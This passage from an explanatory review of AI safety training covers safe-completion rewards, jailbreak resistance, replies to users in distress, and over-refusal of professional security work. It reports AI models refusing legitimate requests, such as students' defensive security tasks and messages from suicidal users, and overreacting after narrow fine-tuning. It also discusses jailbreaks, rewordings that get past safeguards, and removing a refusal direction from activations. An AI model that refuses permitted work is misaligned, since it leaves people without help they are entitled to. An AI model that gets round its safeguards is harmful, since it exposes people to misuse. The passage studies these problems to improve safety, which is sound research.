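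The supervised examples then taught three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays at a general level, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply *i* to a safety-related prompt received two scores between 0 and 1, which OpenAI multiplied:

$$r_i=h_i\cdot s_i$$

The safety score *s* is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the reply does what the user asked or helps in another way, such as by offering a good alternative. Invented scores for the fireworks question show the effect.

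| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| One-line refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Helpfulness can't make up for a safety score of zero, and a bare refusal earns very little. In the *CHASE* experiment, by contrast, any refusal earned at least 0.55.

The formula can still reward undesirable behaviour. A fully helpful reply with a minor violation, scoring 0.7 for safety, would earn 0.70, more than the perfectly safe partial answer in the table. A good alternative can also earn a high helpfulness score, so a model might learn to redirect users it could have answered directly. How often either happens depends on how accurate the two scoring models are.

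### Comparing safe-completions with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested the new method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. One learned to either comply or refuse, and the other received safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same data for everything else. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. People used both of these models in practice, but the two differ in many ways besides their safety training.

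The main test used the sample of about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts sorted by apparent intent. Two thirds concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest involved hate, sensitive information or erotic content. Each model wrote four replies to every prompt. An automated grader used OpenAI's policy to judge whether each reply was safe. Helpfulness was scored from 1 to 4 and averaged over the safe replies. The table shows how safe-completion training changed the results.

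| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Gain | Gain |
| Dual-use | Gain | Small gain | Gain of 9 percentage points | Gain |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | Gain of 10 percentage points | Large gain |

The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model can gain a point or two just by refusing more constructively, which the training rewarded. A flat refusal scores 1, a refusal with some safety education scores 2, and one with useful alternatives can score 3. Natural hard cases should mostly fall in the benign and dual-use groups, where the controlled experiment found small gains. Some may also be in the malicious group, since the classifier tended to put arguable dual-use prompts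 there.

Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of GPT-5's unsafe replies to these prompts, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results could partly reflect training and testing against the same policy, but human reviewers who had not seen the policy reached similar conclusions. Three to five reviewers compared the models' replies to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. When GPT-5 was compared with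 o3, reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's replies and 85% of o3's as safe, and found GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

This is good evidence that what a developer rewards affects how a model handles ambiguity. It is only indirect evidence about transfer, because both models in the controlled pair had the same amount of safety training and nobody varied the number of jailbreaks in it. The comparison also changed the example answers and the reward together, so either could have caused the gains. Still, it suggests that a poor result from training on jailbreaks with refusals as the only target may not apply to a developer who trains on the same jailbreaks and rewards useful, safe replies.

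### When general answers are still harmful

A partial answer protects people only if it leaves out what a harmful user needs. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 115 sets of prompts, mostly written by GPT-5.4. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. The researchers gave the prompts to 20 models and sorted the replies to the dual-use prompts by the kind of help each reply gave.

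| Reply to a dual-use prompt | Share of replies | Share of these judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer | 22% | 52% |

Replies that discussed a topic in general terms were unsafe slightly more often than direct answers. Uppaal and colleagues explain that a reply without any steps can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. Models were also less likely to stay safe across all three versions of a task when it called for an explanation or troubleshooting than when it called for a plan. This suggests that they detect requests for instructions more readily than other requests that could reveal the same knowledge.

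The table doesn't prove that changing the kind of reply would make a given answer safer, because the models chose how to respond. They may have kept to general discussion on the riskiest prompts and answered the mildest ones directly. But the gap between general discussion and help with a safer task is large, and help with a safer task also gives users something they can use. GPT-5's reply about fireworks combined the two, giving general advice on standards and offering to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

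The models were also sensitive to wording, as o3 had been. In 53% of the sets, a model replied safely to all five wordings of the dual-use prompt. In 21% every reply was unsafe, and in 25% the replies were mixed. GPT-5.4 scored highest for safe, helpful replies to dual-use prompts, at 0.63 out of 1. Yet when the researchers showed it the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of reply was appropriate, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal. More practice at recognising risky prompts would not fix that problem, because the model often recognised them already.

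The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies, and in a check on dual-use prompts its harm scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 on a 0-to-3 scale.

### Asking what the user means

A model can also ask a question, such as "Is this for a licensed display?", before it decides how much to say. An honest user would have to send one extra message, but a bomb-maker can answer yes. Asking is therefore more useful when the model is unsure what an honest user wants than when it is unsure whether the user is honest.

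Models have tended not to ask for clarification, even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no country or year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when they were simply given the question, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards models for replies that people rate as helpful, which does little to encourage them to show uncertainty.

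These were older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and none of the questions involved safety. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that reasoning models ask for clarification more often than other models, and that people seldom ask about ambiguous language, apparently because leaving some things vague makes conversation more efficient. A model that questioned every ambiguity would be tiresome to use.

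Asking the user to clarify is worthwhile only if the model makes good use of the answer. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 398 requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, which simulated users explained in later messages. For each request, the researchers listed the harmless information that the user needed. The table shows what share of this information four of the 14 models supplied, and what share of conversations contained a harmful reply.

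| Model | Information in first reply | Information when the request stated its purpose | Information after later explanations | Harmful first replies | Conversations with a harmful reply after explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
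| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Each of these models gave at least roughly twice as much useful information when the user explained the purpose of the request, but the accompanying drop in safety varied enormously. Longer conversations account for only part of the change, by giving a model more chances both to help and to make mistakes. When the user objected or rephrased the request without explaining its purpose, GPT-5.4 supplied just 42.8% of the useful information.

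Follow-ups that explained the user's purpose without repeating the request produced about as much extra information as follow-ups that repeated the request with the purpose included, and added less than half as much harm. A clarifying question should therefore probably ask what the user is trying to do, and the model should then answer that need rather than the original wording. The users in Zheng and colleagues' study volunteered their explanations, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have asked for them.

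Telling a model to ask doesn't seem to make it a better judge of requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models different system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's message. They then separated each model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, *d′*, from its general reluctance to refuse, *c*:

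$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

*H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 20% of safe ones has a *d′* of about 2.1. If training raised those figures to 97% and 40%, *d′* would still be about 2.1, because the model would be refusing more unsafe requests only by refusing more requests of both kinds.

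This distinction is also useful beyond system prompts. For example, when Gupta, Shah and Zhang trained Llama 3 on hard jailbreaks alone, it became harder to attack but worse at telling jailbreaks from harmless prompts that resemble them. Counting every failed attack as a refusal, its *d′* fell from about 2.0 to 1.0.

In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, models told to ask about unclear requests had an average *d′* of 2.28, compared with 2.46 for models told to answer directly where possible. System prompts had a much larger effect on how readily models refused. The small difference in *d′* may come from the scoring, which counts a clarifying question about an unsafe request as a failure to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that standard tests often count clarifying questions as refusals instead, which penalises a model for asking about safe requests. They tested the three most advanced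 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on at most 30 requests each.

### Jailbreak resistance and borderline requests in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, suggests that jailbreak resistance and good handling of borderline requests can improve together. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, the new model also handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer needless warnings. It did better in conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent became clear only gradually. A model that improves on both harmful and harmless requests has become better at telling them apart, or at finding replies that suit both.

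Astra's robustness training may have contributed to the improvements, but OpenAI also changed the data used in earlier training and the grading during reinforcement learning. The tests also favour newer models, because OpenAI built its set of difficult conversations around cases that existing models handled badly, and attackers had designed the jailbreaks to defeat earlier models. However, OpenAI included jailbreaks from an attacker that it had not used in training, so the improvement in jailbreak resistance is more convincing than the improvement on borderline requests.

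Anthropic's results are less consistent. On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on harmful requests, and Anthropic reports that it had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the model had become more capable at cybersecurity. The model's classifiers still block some harmless or borderline uses, though they make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. Greater resistance to misuse has therefore sometimes come with better treatment of borderline requests and sometimes with worse, and none of these reports isolates the effect of adversarial training.

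OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom its systems flag as potentially high risk. Two people could now send the same ambiguous question about fireworks and get different replies. This avoids the need for one reply that suits everyone, but it depends on the flags being right, and a legitimate user flagged by mistake would get less help than before.

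## Does resistance to jailbreaks carry over to users in distress?

Ambiguous requests resemble jailbreaks because the model may need to withhold information in both cases. Messages from people in distress often contain no request that a model should refuse. A model can fail someone who hasn't slept in four days by refusing to talk, but also by agreeing that life is pointless, overlooking the danger or giving only a crisis line number. Training against jailbreaks doesn't obviously teach a model to avoid the last three mistakes.

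The evidence so far suggests that resistance to jailbreaks carries over weakly at best to conversations with users in distress, and that models improve when developers train or instruct them specifically for these conversations. It comes from developers' safety reports, which give jailbreak and mental-health scores for successive models, and from studies of how models, mostly smaller ones, respond to suicidal users. This evidence is less direct than the best test, which would train one model with jailbreak data and one without, then compare their replies to people in distress.

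### GPT-5 before and after October 2025

OpenAI had no standard tests for delusions or emotional dependence when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, released on 3 October. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions. The mental-health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional-reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Each score is the share of replies that an automated grader found acceptable under OpenAI's policies. The last column shows the fall in failures as a share of the August failures.

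| Test | August | October | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |
| Jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 92.6% | 95.7% | 42% |
| Jailbreaks, violence | 94.2% | 96.8% | 45% |
| Jailbreaks, abuse, disinformation and hate | 96.7% | 98.1% | 42% |
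| Jailbreaks, sexual content | 95.4% | 96.9% | 33% |

The August model resisted more than nine in ten jailbreaks in every category, but only about a quarter of its replies on the mental-health test were acceptable. Its self-harm scores were much higher, perhaps because refusing to give self-harm instructions takes much the same skill as refusing to give a bomb recipe.

A user with delusions may not ask for anything harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of someone who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts and begs for help to stop it. The updated model replied that no aircraft could do that, acknowledged how frightened the user was, and suggested ways to calm down and people to contact. Agreeing about the aircraft would have been the worst reply, but a refusal would also have left the user without help.

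Training aimed at these conversations probably caused most of the jump. Clinicians wrote ideal replies to mental-health prompts, and OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour. But the company hasn't disclosed the full training mixture for either version, including how much jailbreak data each contained, so training on jailbreaks and training on distress could each have contributed to both the gains on distress and the smaller gains against jailbreaks.

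The scores also exaggerate the gap between the two abilities. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers an older model's score, just as choosing images that a classifier got wrong lowered scores on ImageNet-A. The jailbreak tests used known attacks, which developers may already have trained against. The categories also follow different policies, so a one-line refusal can pass a jailbreak test but isn't enough as a reply to someone with delusions.

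Estimates from real conversations are less affected by this selection. OpenAI estimates that, compared with the August model, the update reduced undesired replies in production traffic by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance. These reductions are smaller than the 90% and 95% on the tests.

### Models that improved on one and not the other

Two weeks after the addendum, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported results for five models.

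| Model | Jailbreaks resisted | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August | 68.3% | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October | 85.0% | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 97.6% | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 97.4% | 46.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 96.7% | 68.4% | 78.5% |

The August model resisted far fewer jailbreaks here than in the first addendum, so it is a weaker example of a robust model that failed users in distress. GPT-5 Thinking is a better example because it resisted 97.4% of the jailbreaks but gave acceptable replies in fewer than half of the mental-health cases.

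GPT-5.1 Instant resisted 12.6 percentage points more jailbreaks than the October model it replaced, but scored 6.1 points lower on mental health and 4.1 points lower on emotional reliance. Users weren't necessarily worse off. Early measurements on live traffic pointed to a slight improvement in mental health and a decline in emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. The tests are closer to a worst case because OpenAI typically uses very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly.

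OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.3 Instant but scored about the same on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI treats the jailbreak result as provisional because it is still revising the test. The models differ in many ways, so this result doesn't prove that jailbreak training has no effect on how a model responds to distressed users. But if the effect were strong, the two kinds of score would probably rise and fall together more often.

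By then, OpenAI had changed how it tested these conversations. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who react to what the model writes, so each conversation can develop differently. OpenAI calls these users realistic but adversarial, and reports that the tests have helped it keep improving its models after the older tests became too easy. Adversarial methods may therefore be useful for distress when the adversary searches through conversations with distressed people instead of rewording requests for weapons.

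The scores on these tests are the percentage of messages that passed, which is higher than the percentage of conversations without a failure would be. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3% on self-harm conversations, all of which OpenAI designed to be difficult. If its failures were spread at random, about 60% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one. The actual figure is probably lower because failures tend to cluster in the hardest conversations.

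### Clinicians' ratings and the number of users affected

Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI. They found that the October model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, an older model, for mental health, 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. This supports the automated scores, but it doesn't test the comparison with the August version of GPT-5. The reviewers also came from the same network of clinicians that had helped write the ideal replies.

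The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. That is not much higher than the 68% expected if two clinicians each rejected a fifth of replies at random. Since experts often disagree about what makes a good reply on this subject, an automated score of 92.6% measures how closely replies follow OpenAI's own guide.

Such conversations are a tiny part of ChatGPT's traffic, but they involve many people. OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 are below. Some users and messages fall into more than one group.

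| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October rate still applied, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

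The low rates also make live measurements imprecise. In a trial with 100,000 messages, about 50 would show signs of suicidal thoughts. If the model answered 5% of those badly, the developer would see two or three failures, too few to tell a better model from a worse one.

### How eight models replied to suicidal posts

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied posts that people had written for their own reasons. They used 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 social-media posts from a dataset for detecting self-harm, and 243 posts from X that annotators had labelled as self-harm. The writers were addressing other people, not a chatbot, but their posts are much closer to natural hard cases than prompts written for a test.

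Eight models replied to each post under four conditions. In the baseline, the prompt asked only for a kind, clear and helpful reply. In the second condition, the model also received a label describing signs of suicide risk or self-harm in the post. In the third, it received a protocol that clinicians helped write instead of the label, and in the fourth, it received both.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged every reply. It counted a reply as a refusal if the tested model declined to help, only referred the writer elsewhere, or offered sympathy that would fit almost any post. It also flagged a reply if it found at least one of 29 possible problems, such as overlooking signs of danger, giving inaccurate information or agreeing with a harmful belief. The table shows results for five of the models on the Reddit posts.

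| Model | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, label | Refusals, protocol | Flagged, baseline | Flagged, label | Flagged, protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 18.6% | 10.7% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% |
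| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% |

Refusal was a serious problem for two models and a small one for the rest. Gemma almost never refused, so it would have scored nearly full marks on a test that counted only refusals. But the judge flagged more than half of its replies, mostly because they missed signs of distress or failed to respond to them.

Telling the models that a post showed signs of suicide risk made some of them more willing to engage but didn't consistently make their replies safer. On the Reddit posts, the share of flagged replies rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. Results on the other posts were mixed. On the self-harm dataset, the share fell from 45.8% to 26.1% for MedGemma, a medical model. On the X posts, the share of Gemma's replies containing inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The errors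 included irrelevant support services and unnecessary advice to escalate.

The prompt's wording may have caused part of the harm. It told the models not to mention the labels explicitly, which could have discouraged them from naming the risk of suicide. The judge flagged replies that failed to respond to that risk. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that recognition alone is not enough than that it makes replies worse.

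The clinicians' protocol had a much larger effect. It sorts posts into three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model should say plainly that it is worried, acknowledge the person's distress, give emergency and helpline numbers, encourage them to contact someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe. It should do this in about 150 words, without coping exercises or general advice. At the lowest level, it should give practical help and not raise suicide unless the post calls for it.

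The protocol significantly reduced the share of flagged replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were on the small set of X posts. When the label was added to the protocol, the reduction was significant in all 24. These reductions came without retraining, so the models could already write safer replies and needed only clear instructions about what to write.

However, the protocol addresses some of the failures on the judge's list. It requires the model to respond to signs of suicide risk and supplies correct helpline numbers, and the judge checks for missed signs and inaccurate resources. A short reply without general advice is also less likely to contain an error. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't establish whether a person in crisis would find a reply supportive or seek help because of it. Under the protocol, the writer who asked not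 to be given just a phone number would still get one, but with some acknowledgement and a question.

### Removing refusals without improving the replies

Goel and colleagues then looked for the cause of the refusals. In each of six open models, they calculated a refusal direction, which is a direction in the model's activations that makes refusal more or less likely. They calculated it from 255 harmful instructions and 255 harmless ones, after removing the five harmful ones that mentioned suicide or self-harm. If these models handled suicidal users separately from harmful requests, this direction should have been largely unrelated to how they treated the posts.

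The direction predicted refusals well in Llama and Phi, the two models that refused most. The researchers measured how far each post moved the activations along the direction, then compared posts that the model explicitly refused with posts it engaged with. For Llama, a randomly chosen refused post scored higher than a randomly chosen post it engaged with 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the dataset. For Phi, the range was 73% to 90%. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the other models refused too rarely for a reliable test.

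To find out whether the direction helped to cause the refusals, the researchers removed it while the models were replying. If *h* is the list of activations and *d̂* is the refusal direction scaled to length one, the edited activations are:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

The product *h* · *d̂* measures how far the activations point in the refusal direction, and subtracting that much of the direction leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The researchers tested this on all the posts that each model had originally refused and, where possible, an equal number that it had answered, so refusal rates in this sample are higher than in the full datasets.

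| Model and posts | Refusals before | Refusals after | Flagged before | Flagged after | Replies naming the risk before | Replies naming the risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, Reddit | 35.3% | 18.6% | 44.7% | 71.4% | 49.8% | 38.4% |
| Phi, self-harm dataset | 37.4% | 14.1% | 35.3% | 59.7% | 55.4% | 40.6% |
| Phi, X | 39.9% | 10.1% | 26.8% | 42.8% | 33.3% | 18.1% |
| Llama, Reddit | 34.0% | 0.3% | 48.2% | 71.9% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
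| Llama, self-harm dataset | 29.6% | 0.7% | 31.0% | 48.6% | 74.3% | 61.6% |
| Llama, X | 39.1% | 0.0% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 55.4% | 39.1% |

Removing the direction that makes these models refuse harmful requests also sharply reduced how often they refused suicidal people, while removing a random direction had much less effect. The same mechanism therefore contributes to both kinds of refusal. Jailbreak training that strengthens it could make the problem worse, although the experiment didn't compare models with different amounts of such training.

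Yet the share of flagged replies rose in five of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the other. Without the refusal direction, a model could answer the sleepless writer with tips about caffeine and screens. That reply would not count as a refusal, but it would not address the sentence about not seeing the point of any of it. A refusal that said "I'm worried about you, please call a crisis line" would at least have addressed it. After the change, the models' replies mentioned the risk of suicide or self-harm less often in all six comparisons, so some of the original refusals probably contained warnings like this.

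Replies to posts the model was already answering may also have got worse. For Phi on the Reddit posts, flagged replies rose by nearly 27 percentage points while refusals fell by about 17, so new replies to previously refused posts are unlikely to account for the whole increase.

Another experiment separated the protocol's effect on refusal from its effect on the quality of replies. The protocol shifted Phi's activations away from refusal. Reversing that shift while keeping the protocol in the prompt raised refusals on the Reddit posts from 1.7% to 10.5%, but flagged replies rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%, far below the original 44.7%. Applying the shift without the protocol reduced refusals from 35.3% to 15.2% but raised flagged replies to 57.4%. The protocol helped mainly by telling the model what a good reply should contain. The mechanism was less clear in Llama, where random shifts of the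 same size reduced refusals about as much as the protocol's shift did.

### Training models to refuse more supportively

Some requests from people in distress, such as those for a method of suicide, call for a refusal. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to make these refusals more helpful. They collected 8,019 prompts about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence, and paired them with replies based on methods from psychology. Each reply gently declines, offers a calming or self-help step, points to outside help and ends with a supportive sentence.

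They tested two ways of teaching this to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. One put the whole approach in the system prompt, with instructions to adapt it to the person. The other fine-tuned the model on 7,019 of the pairs. A larger model graded the replies to 500 other prompts.

| Set-up | Declined | Pointed to outside help | Use of psychological methods, 1–5 | Relevance, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 90.6% | 64.8% | 3.38 | 3.90 |
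| PsychoSafe prompt | 96.0% | 95.2% | 4.56 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned, generic prompt | 100.0% | 99.8% | 3.86 | 3.37 |

The prompt raised the combined score from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. Fine-tuning made the model decline and refer users elsewhere almost every time, but its replies suited users' situations less well than before. It treated some factual or harmless questions as crises. It also responded to some victims and witnesses of violence as if they were planning it, urging them to reflect on their actions when they needed practical help.

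The narrow training data is a likely cause. The researchers wrote only 14 replies, so each was the target for about 500 training prompts on average. The model learned the template without learning when to use it, much as other models had learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak.

This experiment comes closest to testing both jailbreak resistance and reply quality in the same model. The original model complied with 17.1% of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and with 25.4% of versions reworded to get past its safeguards. After fine-tuning, both figures were 0.0%, but the model also gave less relevant replies than the original to people in high-risk situations. The fine-tuning trained the model to refuse plain harmful requests as well as disguised ones, so this isn't a pure test of adversarial training. The relevance scores also come only from prompts in the five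 sensitive areas.

The effect on harmless requests is harder to judge. With the PsychoSafe prompt, the model refused 24.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 13.2% with no system prompt. The fine-tuned model refused only 3.6% of them, but it also refused only 17.0% of the unsafe prompts, down from 59.0%. Barmina and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model treated the unsafe prompts as outside its five subjects. That is hard to reconcile with its perfect score on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm. A different, smaller model judged the XSTest replies, and it may have mistaken supportive refusals for compliance. If so, it could also have counted a crisis message as a proper answer to a harmless question.

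### Danger that emerges over several messages

Many tests use a single message, but signs of distress can be spread over a long conversation or several conversations. Someone might write on Monday that their family would be better off without them, then ask on Thursday how to find a new home for a cat and close a bank account. The second message looks ordinary if the model's input doesn't include the first.

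OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models maintained more than 95% reliability in a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training on warning signs that appear gradually. It also introduces safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a model trained for safety reasoning writes about earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

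Within single long conversations, the changes raised the rate of safe replies by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% and 52%. OpenAI reports only relative gains, so a gain of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

More context could also make a model overreact to someone who once had a bad week. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. But people who had recovered from a crisis would be a small part of such a test, so it could miss overreactions to them. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably misstated what a user had said.

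The skill of reading a message in light of earlier ones could plausibly transfer from jailbreak training to conversations with users in distress. Attackers also spread harmful requests over many messages, and a model that learns to connect them may get better at noticing other patterns. GPT-6 Astra got better at noticing gradual signs of self-harm and also resisted long jailbreak attempts better than earlier models, even though the attackers were quite different from those used in its training. The right replies differ, however, because a model can decline once it recognises an attack but needs to keep talking to a suicidal person.

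OpenAI also trained Astra on safety for teenagers. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas tested for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance, with one of the largest gains on eating disorders. This targeted training is at least as likely as the training against jailbreaks to explain why Astra treats vulnerable users better.

### Results from Anthropic's models

Anthropic tests its models on three groups of requests about suicide and self-harm: clearly dangerous ones, harmless ones, and ambiguous ones such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. In December 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of the clearly dangerous requests, compared with 97.2% for the older Opus 4.1. None of them refused more than 0.075% of the harmless requests. These are strong results, but they cover only the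 clear cases, and the sleepless writer's message would belong in the ambiguous group.

Later models did not improve steadily. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that their cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult to break and that the models very rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects. But some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. Strong protection against misuse and few needless refusals therefore did not guarantee good replies to people in distress. These results don't isolate the effect of training the model itself against attacks, because the cybersecurity protection came partly from separate classifiers.

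Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, released in July, sometimes gave longer and more detailed replies than desirable in conversations about harm reduction (making a risky activity such as drug use less dangerous).

Anthropic largely dealt with the problems in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. It again found that safety instructions in that prompt helped with the later Mythos 5.1. This fits the large effect of the clinicians' protocol, but it means the protection depends on where people use the model. Companies that build apps on Claude write their own system prompts, so a distressed user of one of those apps may get the model without those instructions.

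## Does safety training serve professionals with unusual needs?

Malware analysts have to ask how malware works, and toxicologists have to ask what dose of a drug is lethal. Unlike many people in distress, they usually want exactly the information they request, so a sympathetic reply without it doesn't help them. A model with access only to their messages can't verify their profession.

There is little evidence on professionals with unusual needs, and most of it concerns computer security. It suggests safety-trained models have often refused legitimate professional work. The largest measured improvement came from giving vetted users a model trained to refuse less.

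### Student defenders in a security competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made during the competition. Each received a single reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers knew that the students had permission to defend the systems they were asking about, whereas ordinary chat logs don't record why people ask for something.

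The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate also varied a lot by task.

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening is surprising, because making a server's settings more secure is among the most defensive kinds of security work. The rate may come from a small group of requests, since seven refusals out of 16 would produce it. Most of the 2,390 requests must have been in categories with much lower refusal rates for the average to be 12.2%.

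Campbell and colleagues attribute many of the refusals to vocabulary. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing any of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", but only 11.2% of the others. They call the two groups semantically equivalent, but students wrote the requests for different purposes, and those who used the word "exploit" may also have asked for riskier things. The percentages also imply that only about 118 requests contained any of these words and that these requests account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so nearly nine in ten refusals must have had some other cause.

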